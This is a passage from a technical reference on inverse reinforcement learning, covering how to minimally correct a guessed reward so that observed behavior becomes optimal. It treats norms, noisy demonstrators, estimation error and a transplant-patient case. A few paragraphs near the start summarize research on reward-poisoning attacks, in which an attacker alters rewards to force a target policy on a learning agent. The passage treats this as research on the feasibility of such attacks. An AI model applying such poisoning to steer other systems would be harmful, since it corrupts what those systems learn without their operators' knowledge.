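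The size of a correction therefore means little without a scale. Expressing it as a share of the range of the nominal rewards is unreliable because shaping changes that range. The range is 1 in the original guess and 9 in the normal form, although both need the same correction.

### Restricted rewards

An observer may believe that the reward depends only on the agent's state. In the two-town example, both moves from Home must then have the same reward, so only the towns' rewards affect the choice between them. The minimal correction is 9/9 = 1 under the L1 norm and 9/18 = 0.5 under the L-infinity norm. The restriction does not change the L1 correction here, because the unrestricted correction already leaves the moves' rewards unchanged. For an impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.4, the restriction raises the L1 correction from 0.67 to 1.

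More generally, the observer can describe each state-action pair by features φ(s, a), assume the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·φ(s, a), and solve for the change in θ. The constraints remain linear, so the L1 and L-infinity problems are still linear programs. If the observer measures the size of the correction by the change in θ, the dual compares policies by how much of each feature they collect instead of how often they use each state-action pair. State-only rewards are the special case with one feature per state.

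Such a class always contains a solution if no margin is required, because θ = 0 makes every policy optimal, but it may contain none once a margin is imposed. This happens in the two-state example of Ma and colleagues if the reward can depend only on the state. The observed agent moves at every step. It strictly prefers to move from A only if B has the higher value, and from B only if A does. These conditions contradict each other, so no state-only reward gives this policy a positive margin. Without a margin, the only solutions are constant rewards.

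Ma and colleagues face a similar limit in their second setting, a vehicle under automatic control whose losses are quadratic in its state and in the force applied. An attacker cannot target every policy, because the optimal force is always a linear function of the state, and some linear rules are not optimal for any allowed loss. Ma and colleagues therefore generate the target policy by solving the control problem for a loss that the attacker picks.

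Buchheim and Duer study linear programs whose objective and right-hand sides both depend on restricted parameters. For a single, fully specified target solution, they prove that testing whether the inverse problem has a solution is tractable if the program is in standard form, with equality constraints and nonnegative variables. The program over occupancies has this form. The same test is NP-hard if the program is in natural form, with inequality constraints and variables of either sign.

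*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for linear Markov decision processes, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in known features. The attacker alters rewards while an agent learns over many episodes. The test finds the largest margin by which the target action can beat every alternative in the states that the target policy visits, with the rewards for the target policy's own actions unchanged and the size of θ limited. The attacker can succeed at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes if, and only if, this margin is positive.

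This result concerns only feasibility and does not identify the reward closest to the nominal one. Its conditions are also stricter than necessary for an observer. Suppose an agent chooses a portion of size 1, 2 or 3, the reward is θ times the size, and the observer guesses θ = −1. The agent takes the largest portion. Keeping that portion's reward at −3 fixes θ at −1, so the test fails. But the observer can set θ to 1, which gives the largest portion a margin of 1. If the agent had taken the middle portion, no value of θ would give it a positive margin.

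### The L2 norm and a threshold rule

Much of the work on reward attacks uses the L2 norm. A single choice with no later consequences is enough to compare it with the L1 and L-infinity norms. Suppose the observed action has a nominal reward of 2 and the two alternatives have rewards of 5 and 4. By the fixed-V rule, the observer raises the observed action's reward to a level x and lowers any alternative's reward above x to x, where only the value of x depends on the norm.

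| Norm | Level x | Observed action (2) | First alternative (5) | Second alternative (4) | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | anywhere from 4 to 5 | +2 to +3 | −1 to 0 | 0 | 3 |
| L2 | 3.67 | +1.67 | −1.33 | −0.33 | 2.16 |
| L-infinity | 3.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Under the L1 norm, raising the level from 4 to 5 adds 1 to the increase and removes 1 from the cut to the best alternative, so every level from 4 to 5 gives the same total change. Under the L-infinity norm, the increase equals the largest cut, and the cut to the second alternative can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. Under the L2 norm, the increase equals the sum of the cuts.

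Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, prove the L2 rule for processes in which the agent's actions do not affect where it goes next. The designer can then treat each state separately. In each state that the agent visits, the level x solves

Σ max(0, reward of the alternative − x) = x − reward of the target action + margin,

where the sum runs over the alternatives. The target action gets a reward of x plus the margin. As in the work of Rakhsha and colleagues, the margin is ε divided by the state's scaled occupancy. With no margin, the example gives (5 − x) + (4 − x) = x − 2, so x = 11/3. With a margin of 1, x falls to 3.33, the observed action rises to 4.33, and the size of the correction grows from 2.16 to 2.94.

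When actions affect later states, the L2 norm also accounts for leverage. In the two-town example, it changes each entry in proportion to its leverage, by about 0.05 for the moves and 0.49 for the towns, a pattern between those of the L1 and L-infinity corrections. The minimal L2 correction is always unique, so it does not depend on the solver, but it still depends on how the observer describes the states. When City is split into day and night, the cuts there shrink to 0.34 and 0.31, and the increase in Country grows to 0.66.

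### Several acceptable policies

All these programs assume that the observer knows which policy must be optimal. Sometimes the observer knows only that it belongs to some set. For example, they may have seen that the agent avoided certain actions, but not what it did instead. Finding the smallest correction that makes at least one policy in the set optimal can be much harder.

The feasible rewards no longer form a convex set, so they cannot be the feasible set of a linear program. Suppose an agent chooses once between A, B and C, and the observer knows only that it did not choose C. Rewards of 3, 0 and 2 make A the best choice, and rewards of 0, 3 and 2 make B the best. Both are acceptable, but their average is 1.5, 1.5 and 2, which makes C the best. The observer could solve a separate linear program for each acceptable policy, but with 20 states and two acceptable actions in each, there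 are about a million policies.

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, found that a linear program can compute the incentives an interested party needs to offer to induce a particular policy. The problem is NP-hard if the party instead wants the policy most valuable to it among those it can induce.

Banihashem and colleagues study a designer who seeks the smallest L2 change to the reward that keeps an approximately optimal agent away from forbidden actions. They show that this change is hard even to approximate well in general. For a reward with N entries and any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where a change of size ξ is enough from cases where the smallest change is more than ξ√(N¹⁻ᵖ). The proof is a reduction from exact cover by sets of three, a classic hard problem. The reward design problem becomes easy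 if actions do not affect transitions, because the acceptable policy that requires the smallest change then takes the highest-reward acceptable action in each state.

For the general case, they propose a local search. It starts from the acceptable policy that performs best under the original reward, bans one of its actions at a time, and keeps the new policy if that improves the objective, which combines the size of the change with the policy's performance. In one test grid, the agent earns extra reward for walking on grass that the designer wants to protect. The best acceptable policy took a detour to the same goal and had an objective value of 9.46, where lower is better. The search found a policy that went to a different goal. This policy earned less but required a smaller change to the reward, and its objective value was 7.92.

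Their theorem leaves open whether an efficient method exists for the L-infinity norm. Measured by the L2 norm, a minimal L-infinity correction is at most √N times the size of the minimal L2 correction, and this factor is just outside the range that the theorem rules out.

The two norms can differ in this way for spanning trees, which are sets of links that connect every point in a network without forming a loop. Bérczi, Mendoza-Cadena and Soto (2025), in *Subset-Constrained Inverse Matroid Optimization*, study a general class of problems that includes finding the spanning tree with the greatest total weight. In one variant, the goal is to change the weights as little as possible so that at least one of the heaviest trees uses only allowed links. They solve this variant efficiently under the L-infinity norm by raising the weight of every allowed link and lowering the weight of every other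 link by the same amount, but it is NP-hard under the L1 norm.

Under the L-infinity norm, changing extra links by the same amount does not increase the total correction, so there is no need to decide which allowed tree to support. Under the L1 norm, each extra change adds to the total, so the choice of tree matters. The hardness proof uses the Steiner tree problem, which is to find the lowest-weight set of links that connects certain points in a network. Spanning trees are not policies, so this does not prove that decision processes behave the same way.

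Bérczi and colleagues also show that a stricter requirement can make the problem easier to solve. If every tree made of allowed links has to be optimal, the problem is tractable under both norms. Similarly, if the observer of a decision process requires every acceptable action to be optimal, each one adds an equality constraint and the problem is again a linear program. The resulting correction is valid for the original problem, but it may be larger than necessary because it makes the agent indifferent among all the acceptable policies, when only one of them had to be optimal.

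## Noisy behavior and estimated transitions

The programs so far assume an agent that never slips and an observer who knows its policy and the transition probabilities exactly. Real agents make mistakes, and real observers work from a limited record. The exact program is fragile on both counts because it makes every action the agent takes optimal, however rarely the agent takes it. (Calculations and examples in this section are original to this reference unless a source is named.)

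### Five trips in a hundred

Suppose the agent in the two-town example moves to City 95 times in 100 and to Country the other 5 times. Under the nominal reward it earns 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, so its regret is only 0.45 and the guess looks nearly right. But the agent sometimes moves to Country, so the exact program requires Country to be as good as City. An agent that always moves to Country needs the same correction, of size 1 under the L1 norm and 0.45 under the L-infinity norm. (The second number equals the regret by coincidence.)

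The ratio of regret to occupancy change shows why. Both the regret and the occupancy change from switching to City are a twentieth of what they were for the agent that always chose Country, so their ratio is the same. It stays the same for any positive frequency of Country trips and drops to zero when there are none.

More data makes the problem worse. If the agent slips 5 percent of the time, an observer who watches ten trips has a 60 percent chance of seeing only moves to City and therefore correcting nothing. After 100 trips, that chance falls to 0.6 percent.

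Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, give three reasons why observed decisions may not look optimal: errors in recording them, departures from optimal choice, and a model of the wrong form. They point out that with noise, there can be no parameters that make all the observed decisions optimal. In reward correction, the zero reward always does, so the program still has a solution, but the reward it returns no longer favors one action over another.

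### Allowing some regret

One repair is to let the observed policy fall short of the optimum by at most τ under the corrected reward:

minimize ‖δ‖

subject to

V(s) ≥ r̂(s, a) + δ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every s and a,

Σₛ α(s) V(s) − (r̂ + δ)·x ≤ τ.

The last line keeps the observed policy's return within τ of the upper bound given by V. The constraints are still linear because the occupancies x are data. According to Aswani and colleagues, Chan and co-authors relaxed the duality condition this way for general linear programs in 2014.

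For the 95-to-5 agent, the regret is 0.05 times City's lead over Country, so a tolerance of τ allows City a lead of up to 20τ. For the agent that always chooses Country, the same tolerance allows a lead of only τ.

| Tolerance τ | 95-to-5 agent, L1 | 95-to-5 agent, L-infinity | Always Country, L1 | Always Country, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
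| 0.45 or slightly more | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

Any τ of at least 0.45 leaves the nominal reward alone for the 95-to-5 agent, while the other agent still needs almost the full correction. For τ > 0, the general formula becomes

size of the minimal correction = max over all policies of (regret − τ) ÷ dual norm of (x′ − x),

or zero if no policy has a regret above τ.

The starting probabilities now matter, unlike in the exact program. In the earlier example with two unconnected settings, the agent starts in the copy only one time in ten. A tolerance of 0.18 covers the copy's whole share of the regret, so its rewards can stay unchanged and the L1 correction falls from 1.2 to 1. Using that tolerance in the original would lower the correction by only 0.02. The program therefore applies the tolerance first to mistakes in the setting the agent rarely enters.

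### Charging for regret

The observer can instead put a price λ on regret and minimize

‖δ‖ + λ [Σₛ α(s) V(s) − (r̂ + δ)·x]

subject to the same inequalities for V. Chan and colleagues show that minimizing the regret term alone is a linear program when the forward problem is linear, and they note that the algorithms adapt easily to a second term in the objective. Here that term is the distance from the guess.

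Under the L1 norm, lowering City's reward by 1 reduces the regret of the 95-to-5 agent by 0.45. The change is worthwhile only if 0.45λ is greater than 1, so λ must exceed 2.22. For the agent that always chooses Country, the threshold is 0.11. At λ = 1, the observer corrects the guess only when the agent goes to Country on more than one trip in nine.

In this example, the penalty gives either no correction or the full one, except exactly at the threshold, while a tolerance can give any correction in between. The tolerance also has to scale with the reward. If the reward for City is 100 instead of 1, a τ of 0.45 becomes 45, but λ stays the same because the correction and the regret grow by the same factor.

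The soft-margin program in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* penalizes slack separately for each action the demonstrator passed up, with the same weight for every action. The penalty depends on how much better the action would have been but not on how often the agent could have taken it, so a mistake in a rarely visited state counts as much as an equally large one in a frequently visited state.

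### Choosing the tolerance

An observer who knows how often similar agents slip can set τ to the regret those slips would cause under the nominal reward. With a slip rate of 5 percent and a loss of 9 per slip, τ is 0.45. The program then corrects the nominal reward only if that reward and the expected slips together do not explain the behavior.

A tolerance of 0.45 leaves no margin for sampling error. Even if the true slip rate is 5 percent, a sample of 100 trips has a 38 percent chance of containing six or more to Country. With six, the estimated regret is 0.54, and a tolerance of 0.45 gives an L1 correction of 0.17. This is much smaller than the correction of 1 in the exact program, but it is still caused by sampling error. The standard error of the regret is about 0.2, so adding two standard errors raises τ to about 0.84.

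Measuring the shortfall from the optimum as a percentage, which Chan and colleagues call relative suboptimality, may be no easier to justify than using an absolute amount. The 95-to-5 agent falls short by 5 percent, but adding 1 to every reward turns the same shortfall into 2.4 percent without changing any preference.

When no slip rate is known, the 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues suggests starting with a loose tolerance and tightening it while checking performance on validation data. The observer can also solve the correction program at a range of tolerances and report the correction at each one. A correction that disappears at a tolerance of 0.45 is much weaker evidence against the guess than one that persists until the tolerance reaches 9.

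#### What one policy cannot settle

The observer cannot learn both the reward and the tolerance from the 95-to-5 policy. If City leads by 9, the agent's regret is 0.45. If the towns tie, the regret is 0. If Country leads by 1, the agent makes the wrong choice 95 times in 100 and its regret is 0.95. Each of these rewards fits the behavior when the tolerance is set to the corresponding regret.

The average policy also does not show who made the trips. One agent that occasionally goes to Country by mistake can produce the same occupancies as a group of 100 agents in which five always go there. *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (2025) distinguishes noise in the decision from noise in the objective. When the noise is in the objective, the agent's reward varies from trip to trip, and every trip may be optimal for the agent's reward at the time. Allowing regret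 treats the Country trips as mistakes, which would misdescribe such an agent.

Recording errors add another ambiguity. *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions* (2017) proves that two methods that minimize the suboptimality of the recorded decisions cannot separate recording noise from suboptimal choice. In its example, the agent's true tolerance is 1, but the estimates grow without limit as the recording noise increases.

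The paper's estimator recovers both the tolerance and the objective as data accumulates. It needs independent observations under varying circumstances, a known range for the recording noise, and an agent whose choices spread over all the options within its tolerance. Different parameters must also produce distinguishable behavior. One policy in one decision process does not meet this last condition, so the observer would need either observations of the agent facing other choices or outside knowledge about its slips.

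More data does not make up for a wrong model of noise. Aswani and colleagues prove that two earlier slack-based methods converge to wrong parameters even with unlimited data. The penalized program can also settle on the wrong reward. At λ = 3, it corrects the guess by 1 under the L1 norm even if the 95-to-5 agent holds exactly the nominal reward and the data are unlimited. Aswani and colleagues give a method that converges to the correct parameters by estimating the underlying optimal decisions together with the parameters, but they prove that the resulting problem is NP-hard.

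### Estimating occupancies and transitions from data

An observer with a finite record has to estimate how often the agent visits each entry and where each action leads. Small errors in the estimated transitions can have large effects. Suppose the observer believes that an agent in City stays forever, but it has a 5 percent chance of being forced out to Country at each step. City is then worth 6.9 on arrival instead of 10, and the regret of moving to Country falls from 9 to 6.2. Over 20 observed steps in City, there is a 36 percent chance that the agent is never forced out.

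The 2024 linear-programming method of Kim and colleagues is the natural starting point. It does not assume known transition probabilities and uses N independent trajectories of H steps from one demonstrator. It estimates each occupancy by averaging discounted visit counts over the trajectories, and uses the same counts to estimate the flow from state to state.

Because of sampling error, the true occupancies may not satisfy the estimated flow equations. Kim and colleagues therefore let the equations be off by a small amount, and they accept any reward between −1 and 1 for which the remaining duality gap is at most a chosen limit. If η is the total absolute error allowed in the flow equations, the last constraint of the tolerance program becomes

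Σₛ α(s) V(s) + η maxₛ |V(s)| − (r̂ + δ)·x̂ ≤ τ,

where x̂ is the estimated occupancy measure. (This is their condition rewritten for unscaled occupancies and a nominal reward.) The new term is a safety allowance. It makes a reward harder to accept if its values are large, since errors in the flow then matter more. The tolerance has to be large enough to cover the allowance. With η = 0.05 and V(City) = 10, the allowance is 0.5, so a tolerance of 0.45 would force a correction even for an agent that always goes to City.

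#### What the guarantee covers

Kim and colleagues compare the demonstrator with rival policies whose occupancy of every entry is at most B times the demonstrator's. Their theorem says that, with high probability, the demonstrator's regret relative to any of these rivals is at most

ε + (1 + B)γᴴ + an error of order B √(|S||A| / N),

where ε is the limit on the duality gap and |S||A| is the number of state-action pairs. Returns here use occupancies that sum to 1. The middle term comes from cutting the trajectories off after H steps, and more trajectories do not reduce it.

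The bound can be very loose. The paper's experiment has 10 states, 2 actions and 20-step trajectories, with γ = 0.95, so γᴴ is 0.36. If the demonstrator visits all ten states, covering every rival under the paper's rule requires a B of at least 10. The middle term is then at least 3.9, even though two policies cannot differ by more than 2 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Reducing the main sampling term to 0.1 at 95 percent confidence would require about 1.9 million trajectories, even if they were very long.

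The paper's claim that a large enough B includes every policy holds only if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action that a rival policy might take. Suppose the agent always moves to Country and the observer considers a reward of −1 for each step there and 0 everywhere else. City would be better under this reward, but the data contain no trips to City, so the estimated program has no alternative to Country and accepts the reward once there is enough data.

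The 95-to-5 agent does not have this problem because it takes both moves, and a B of 20 covers every policy. Its slips make the exact correction unreliable, but they also let the observer learn where the other move leads.

In 200 runs for each sample size, the linear program generally recovered the optimal behavior better than a maximum-likelihood method. A duality-gap limit of 0.001/√N worked better than 0.01/√N. Adding human comparisons between trajectories improved the results further, and numerical ratings helped more than choices of the better trajectory.

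The test suited the method, which assigns a reward of 0 to any state-action pair missing from the data. In every state, the true reward was 1.0 for one action and 0.9 for the other, so an optimal demonstrator would never take the second action. Giving the second action a reward of 0 then makes the first look best, which is correct.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

The 2024 method allows a small regret mainly to account for estimation error, while its 2026 successor allows for demonstrators who are actually imperfect. In the later method, the observer sets an upper limit on each demonstrator's regret and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

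Kim and colleagues' guarantees assume that these declared limits do not exclude any reward the observer hopes to recover. Setting a limit too high leaves more rewards in the set, but setting it too low can remove the true reward. For the 95-to-5 agent, the true limit is 0.045 on their scale, so a declared limit of 0.02 would exclude the nominal reward even if that reward were exactly right.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited and has a low enough declared regret.

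Kim and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the largest regret the truly optimal policy could have under any reward still in the set. They prove two bounds on this worst regret. One applies when some mixture of the demonstrators is close to the optimal policy. The worst regret is then at most the L1 distance between the mixture's occupancy and the optimal policy's, plus the mixture's declared regret. In the 95-to-5 case, this bound is 0.1 + 0.045 = 0.145, while the actual worst regret is 0.047, which occurs under a reward that makes Country slightly better than City.

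The other bound requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's limit is tight enough to rule it out. No demonstrator has to be near-optimal; several demonstrators who are each good at a different part of the task can meet this condition together.

Kim and colleagues tested both situations on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. They drew 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator, set every declared limit to 0.1, and averaged the results over 20 random maps. They compared these results with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that better trajectories are exponentially more likely. The table gives the regret of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, so lower is better.

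| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each new one knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last demonstrator in the first situation knows all 20 portals, so the data then include an optimal policy. The second situation is the harder test because no demonstrator knows more than one portal.

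They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic tasks with five tools, using demonstrators who each knew one tool. This version replaces the strict constraints with a penalty that is zero while regret stays within the declared limit and grows increasingly large beyond it. The trained model preferred the correct response to a nearly correct one 63.7 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 percent with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3 percent, below the 50 percent that a constant reward would give.

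### Trajectories that contradict optimality

An agent sometimes behaves inconsistently because its goal changes along the way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* illustrates this with a snake on a 48 × 48 grid. One cell holds a reward, and when the snake collects it, a new reward appears elsewhere, so the snake may cross the same cell going left and later going right. If a single reward function has to make the whole trajectory optimal, the solver is likely to return the zero function.

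The paper fixes this by cutting the trajectory into segments and estimating a separate reward for each. Within a segment, the program keeps only the states the snake visited and adjusts the transition probabilities so they again sum to 1. If an action would always lead outside these states, the program treats it as staying in the current state.

The test trajectory had 2,022 actions and 48 changes of reward location. The cell with the highest estimated reward was the correct one in every segment, and the estimated rewards predicted 94 percent of the actions. The solver took 0.43 seconds in total. However, the experiment supplied the times when the reward moved, which an observer would normally have to estimate.

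On a separate 16 × 16 grid with a fixed reward and a known optimal policy, the method needed no segments. The estimated reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true reward, where 1 means they are proportional. It gave the right action in 94 percent of states.

Segments would be less useful for the 95-to-5 agent. If each trip is a segment, a trip to Country includes only Home and Country. Choosing to move to City then leaves the agent at Home, where it earns no reward, so the nominal reward already explains the trip to Country. No correction seems necessary, but only because the program has removed City, the alternative the agent passed up. An observer who wants to correct the nominal reward should therefore keep all the states in every segment.

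### Adding a nominal reward

None of these methods starts from an observer's guess about the agent, but each can be adapted.

| Method | How it selects a reward | Nominal reward | How to add one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2024 | Maximizes the demonstrator's lead over a poor policy | None | Minimize the distance from r̂ over the same set |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | Maximizes the demonstrators' average lead over a poor policy | None | Minimize the distance from r̂ over the same set |
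| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* | Maximizes the margin and penalizes the L1 norm of r | Zero, in effect | Penalize the L1 norm of r − r̂ and drop the margin objective |
| *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* | Penalizes slack and the squared size of the reward weights | Zero, in effect | Measure the weights from guessed values |

The 2024 method needs one more change, because it gives a reward of 0 to state-action pairs missing from the data. If an agent always goes to Country, this would remove City's reward before the observer had compared the towns. The result would look like a minimal L1 correction but would come from missing data. The observer should keep the nominal reward for missing pairs and learn their transitions from another source, such as a map.

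The 2026 method's requirement that rewards be nonnegative and sum to 1 would also affect the correction. The two-town guess already meets this requirement, but removing City's reward or raising Country's by 1 would break it. For the agent that always goes to Country, the only minimal L1 correction left is to lower City's reward by 0.5 and raise Country's by 0.5. Under the L-infinity norm, the minimal correction rises from 0.45 to 0.5 because the reward for moving to City cannot fall below zero. The nominal reward already fixes the scale, so the observer can drop the requirement and express the regret limits in the units of the guess.

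## What a correction says about the agent's values

An observer usually wants more from a correction than a reward that fits. They want to know what the agent cares about, and what it will do in a situation where nobody has watched it. Very different agents can behave in the same way, so a reward that explains the behavior may still be wrong about the agent. (Calculations and examples in this section are original to this reference unless a source is named.)

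### Changed rewards and changed values

"Value" has two meanings here. An agent's values, in the ordinary sense, are what it cares about, and the model represents them with the reward. The program also returns the value function V, which is the total reward the agent can expect from each state. A correction changes both the reward and V, and the two changes can be quite different.

| | City pays | Country pays | V(Home) | V(City) | V(Country) |
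|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal reward, best policy | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| L1, lower City | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L1, raise Country | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| L-infinity | 0.55 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Lowering City's reward reduces Home's value by 9, although no reward at Home has changed, because Home was valuable only as the way to City. Someone who read V as a list of the agent's likes and dislikes would wrongly conclude that the agent had lost interest in Home.

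V also depends on where actions lead. If every action in City led to a place with no reward, V(City) would fall from 10 to 1 under the nominal reward, but the reward for the step in City would still be 1. To predict behavior in a new setting, the observer should therefore keep the corrected reward and recompute V.

The value an agent assigns to a state also depends on the transitions it expects. Ghatrani (2021), in *Percentile and inverse optimization in Markov decision processes*, asks which value functions could arise from known rewards if the transition probabilities could vary. Under the nominal reward, Country could have a value of 9 for an agent that expects to end up in City after one step. It could not have a value of 10, because the first step there gives no reward. A high V(Country) can therefore mean that the agent likes Country or that it expects to leave.

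### A third town

Suppose a road opens from Home to a third town after the observer corrects the reward. The observer guesses that this town gives a reward of 0.7 per step, so moving there is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3.

If the observer explained the earlier choice by lowering City's reward, both old towns are worth 0 from Home, and the agent should go to the third town. If the observer raised Country's reward instead, both old towns are worth 9, and the agent should go to Country again, because it chose Country over City before. Splitting the change equally makes the old towns worth 4.5, so the agent should again go to the third town. In general, a minimal L1 correction gives both old towns the same reward c, between 0 and 1, and the agent should go to the third town whenever c is below 0.7.

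The L-infinity correction also makes the old towns worth 4.5 from Home, so it predicts the third town. This prediction is definite only because the L-infinity solution happens to be unique, whereas the L1 corrections tie. The agent's behavior doesn't favor a reward of 0.45 for Country over a reward of 0.8.

### The transplant patient

Erkin and colleagues faced a similar choice of interpretations in their transplant study. They wanted to estimate how patients feel about different states of health from their decisions, because asking them abstract questions has significant drawbacks. Their model describes the patient's health by a MELD score, which rises as liver disease gets worse. At each score, the patient can wait or accept a transplant from a living donor. They used clinical data from several sources to estimate how the disease progresses, how many days patients can expect to live, and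 what patients decided.

The nominal reward counts expected days of life, while the corrected reward is in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which give less weight to time in poor health. Erkin and colleagues assumed that patients maximize QALYs and searched for a constrained change to the expected life days that would make the observed decision optimal. Ghatrani describes their program as an application of Ahuja and Orlin's method, which gives a linear program under either the L1 or the L-infinity norm.

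The correction for one early patient lowered only the rewards before the transplant, by amounts that varied with the patient's health. Erkin and colleagues were surprised that it left the rewards after the transplant unchanged.

A simplified case shows how a constraint can produce this pattern. Suppose a transplant now gives 3,000 days of life, while waiting gives 1,000 days with the disease and then 2,400 after a later transplant. Ignoring discounting, accepting now gives 400 fewer days of life. The two rewards to correct are the reward for a day of waiting and the reward for a day after the transplant.

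| Correction | A day of waiting | A day after the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| L-infinity | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| L-infinity, no day counts for more than 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

Without a ceiling on rewards, the L-infinity correction implies that the patient dislikes living with the disease and especially values life after the transplant. A ceiling of one quality-adjusted day per day of life rules out the second conclusion, and the L1 and L-infinity corrections then agree. The ceiling is reasonable for QALYs, but it makes unchanged rewards after the transplant weak evidence that the patient felt neutral about that time.

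The correction also can't distinguish between the two explanations that Erkin and colleagues gave, poor quality of life and a wish to have the decision over with. The discomfort of the disease and the strain of an unresolved decision both reduce the reward for waiting another day.

This patient was not unusual. *Are Living-Donor Liver Transplants Timed to Maximize Life Expectancy?* (2008) compared the decisions of 387 patients with a model that maximizes life expectancy. About 85 percent had their transplant at a lower MELD score than was optimal under the model. The model predicted a shorter life for about 75 percent, and an average loss of about 1,310 days. The paper notes that quality of life might explain some of the difference, but interprets the result as evidence that many patients have transplants too early. Erkin and colleagues instead assume that a patient who goes early has good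 reasons, and look for the reward that reflects them.

Attitudes to risk are another possible reason. Batun, Schaefer and Roberts (2010), in *Optimal Liver Acceptance Policies for Risk-Sensitive Patients*, looked for the risk preferences that would make each of 468 patients' decisions optimal. Only 61 patients behaved as if they were indifferent to risk, and risk aversion explained another 157. The remaining 250, more than half, would have to be risk-seeking. Batun and colleagues had a preference that fit these patients' decisions, but they concluded that risk attitudes cannot fully explain the timing of the transplants. A reward correction needs the same scrutiny, especially since one that fits always exists.

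### The case for the smallest change

The inference from a minimal correction to the agent's actual reward rests on four premises:

- The agent chose the best policy for its own reward.
- The agent and the observer agree about the available actions and where they lead.
- The agent's reward is probably close to the nominal reward, and the chosen norm measures closeness in the right way.
- The closest reward that fits is a fair stand-in for all the others that fit.

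Without the premise about closeness, there would be no reason to prefer a small correction to a large one. Probability theory can make this premise precise. Suppose the observer's errors in the n reward entries are independent and follow Laplace distributions centered on zero. A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak in the middle and falls off exponentially on both sides. With the same scale b for every entry, the prior density of a correction δ is

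(2b)⁻ⁿ exp(−‖δ‖₁ / b).

The observer then rules out every δ that does not make the behavior optimal and treats the rest as equally compatible with the behavior. Among those, the density is highest where the L1 norm is smallest, so a minimal L1 correction is the most probable. If the entries have different scales b, the norm becomes a weighted L1 norm with weights proportional to 1/b.

For the L-infinity norm, the corresponding prior is

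exp(−‖δ‖∞ / b) / (n! (2b)ⁿ).

The errors are no longer independent under this prior. One can generate them by first drawing a common limit T from a gamma distribution with shape n + 1 and scale b, and then drawing every error uniformly between −T and T. If the observer learns that one entry is badly wrong, T is probably large, so the other entries have probably been wrong by a lot too. Under the Laplace prior, an error in one entry tells the observer nothing about the rest. (Neither prior is the only one that works. Any density that falls steadily as the norm grows has the same most probable correction.)

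The priors also show how strongly the observer should prefer one explanation to another. With b = 1, the Laplace prior makes raising Country's reward by 1 about 3,000 times as probable as raising the reward for the move by 9, the correction that describes an agent who goes there to keep a promise. The L-infinity prior makes changing all four entries by 0.45 only 1.7 times as probable as raising Country's reward by 1. The program returns the L-infinity correction as the sole minimum, although an observer with this prior would have little reason to prefer it to raising Country's reward.

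#### The most probable reward and the rest

The most probable reward can be a poor summary of what the observer should believe. The L1 correction leaves the guessed rewards for both moves from Home unchanged, but under the Laplace prior the probability that any particular entry of the guess is exactly right is zero. The zeros in the correction come from choosing the single most probable reward.

The difference affects what an observer would conclude about the third town. If b is small, the probability spreads almost evenly over all values of c from 0 to 1, so there is about a 70 percent probability that the agent prefers the third town. An observer who used a solver to find one minimal correction would instead get a definite answer, which could depend on the solver.

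The Bayesian reading can also give a margin. *A POMDP Approach for Imputing Rewards to Time-Dependent Breast Cancer Screening Policies* (Buch, 2014) describes an earlier method by Ramachandran and Amir that combines a prior over rewards with an exponential model of the expert's choices. Suppose the agent in the two-town example chooses each move with probability proportional to the exponential of that move's action value. It would then go to Country only half the time if the values were tied, so a reward that favors Country explains the choice better. With b = 1, the most probable reward gives Country a lead of about 2.1, and the total change rises from 1 to 1.23.

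Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, report a distribution over objectives instead of a single estimate. Their algorithms, one for noise in the decisions and one for noise in the objective, sample from this distribution and construct a credible region, which should contain the true objective with a stated probability. In their experiments, the regions contained the true objective at close to the stated rate and shrank as the number of decisions grew.

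Unlike the two priors above, theirs fix the length of the objective vector and let only its direction vary. A prior centered on the nominal direction could serve as the observer's guess, but it would rule out lowering City's reward to 0, since a vector of zeros has no direction. They also prove that the distribution concentrates on the true objective under standard conditions. Here too, different objectives must lead to distinguishable decisions, so watching the same choice a thousand times is not enough to identify the true one.

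#### Are these reasonable beliefs about people?

A Laplace prior suits a guess that is mostly right but has a few large, unrelated errors. For example, an observer might know a friend's tastes well but not know that the friend once had a bad experience in a particular town. The L-infinity prior suits a guess whose entries all come from the same rough procedure, such as a questionnaire with a coarse scale, where the same limit on error should apply to every answer.

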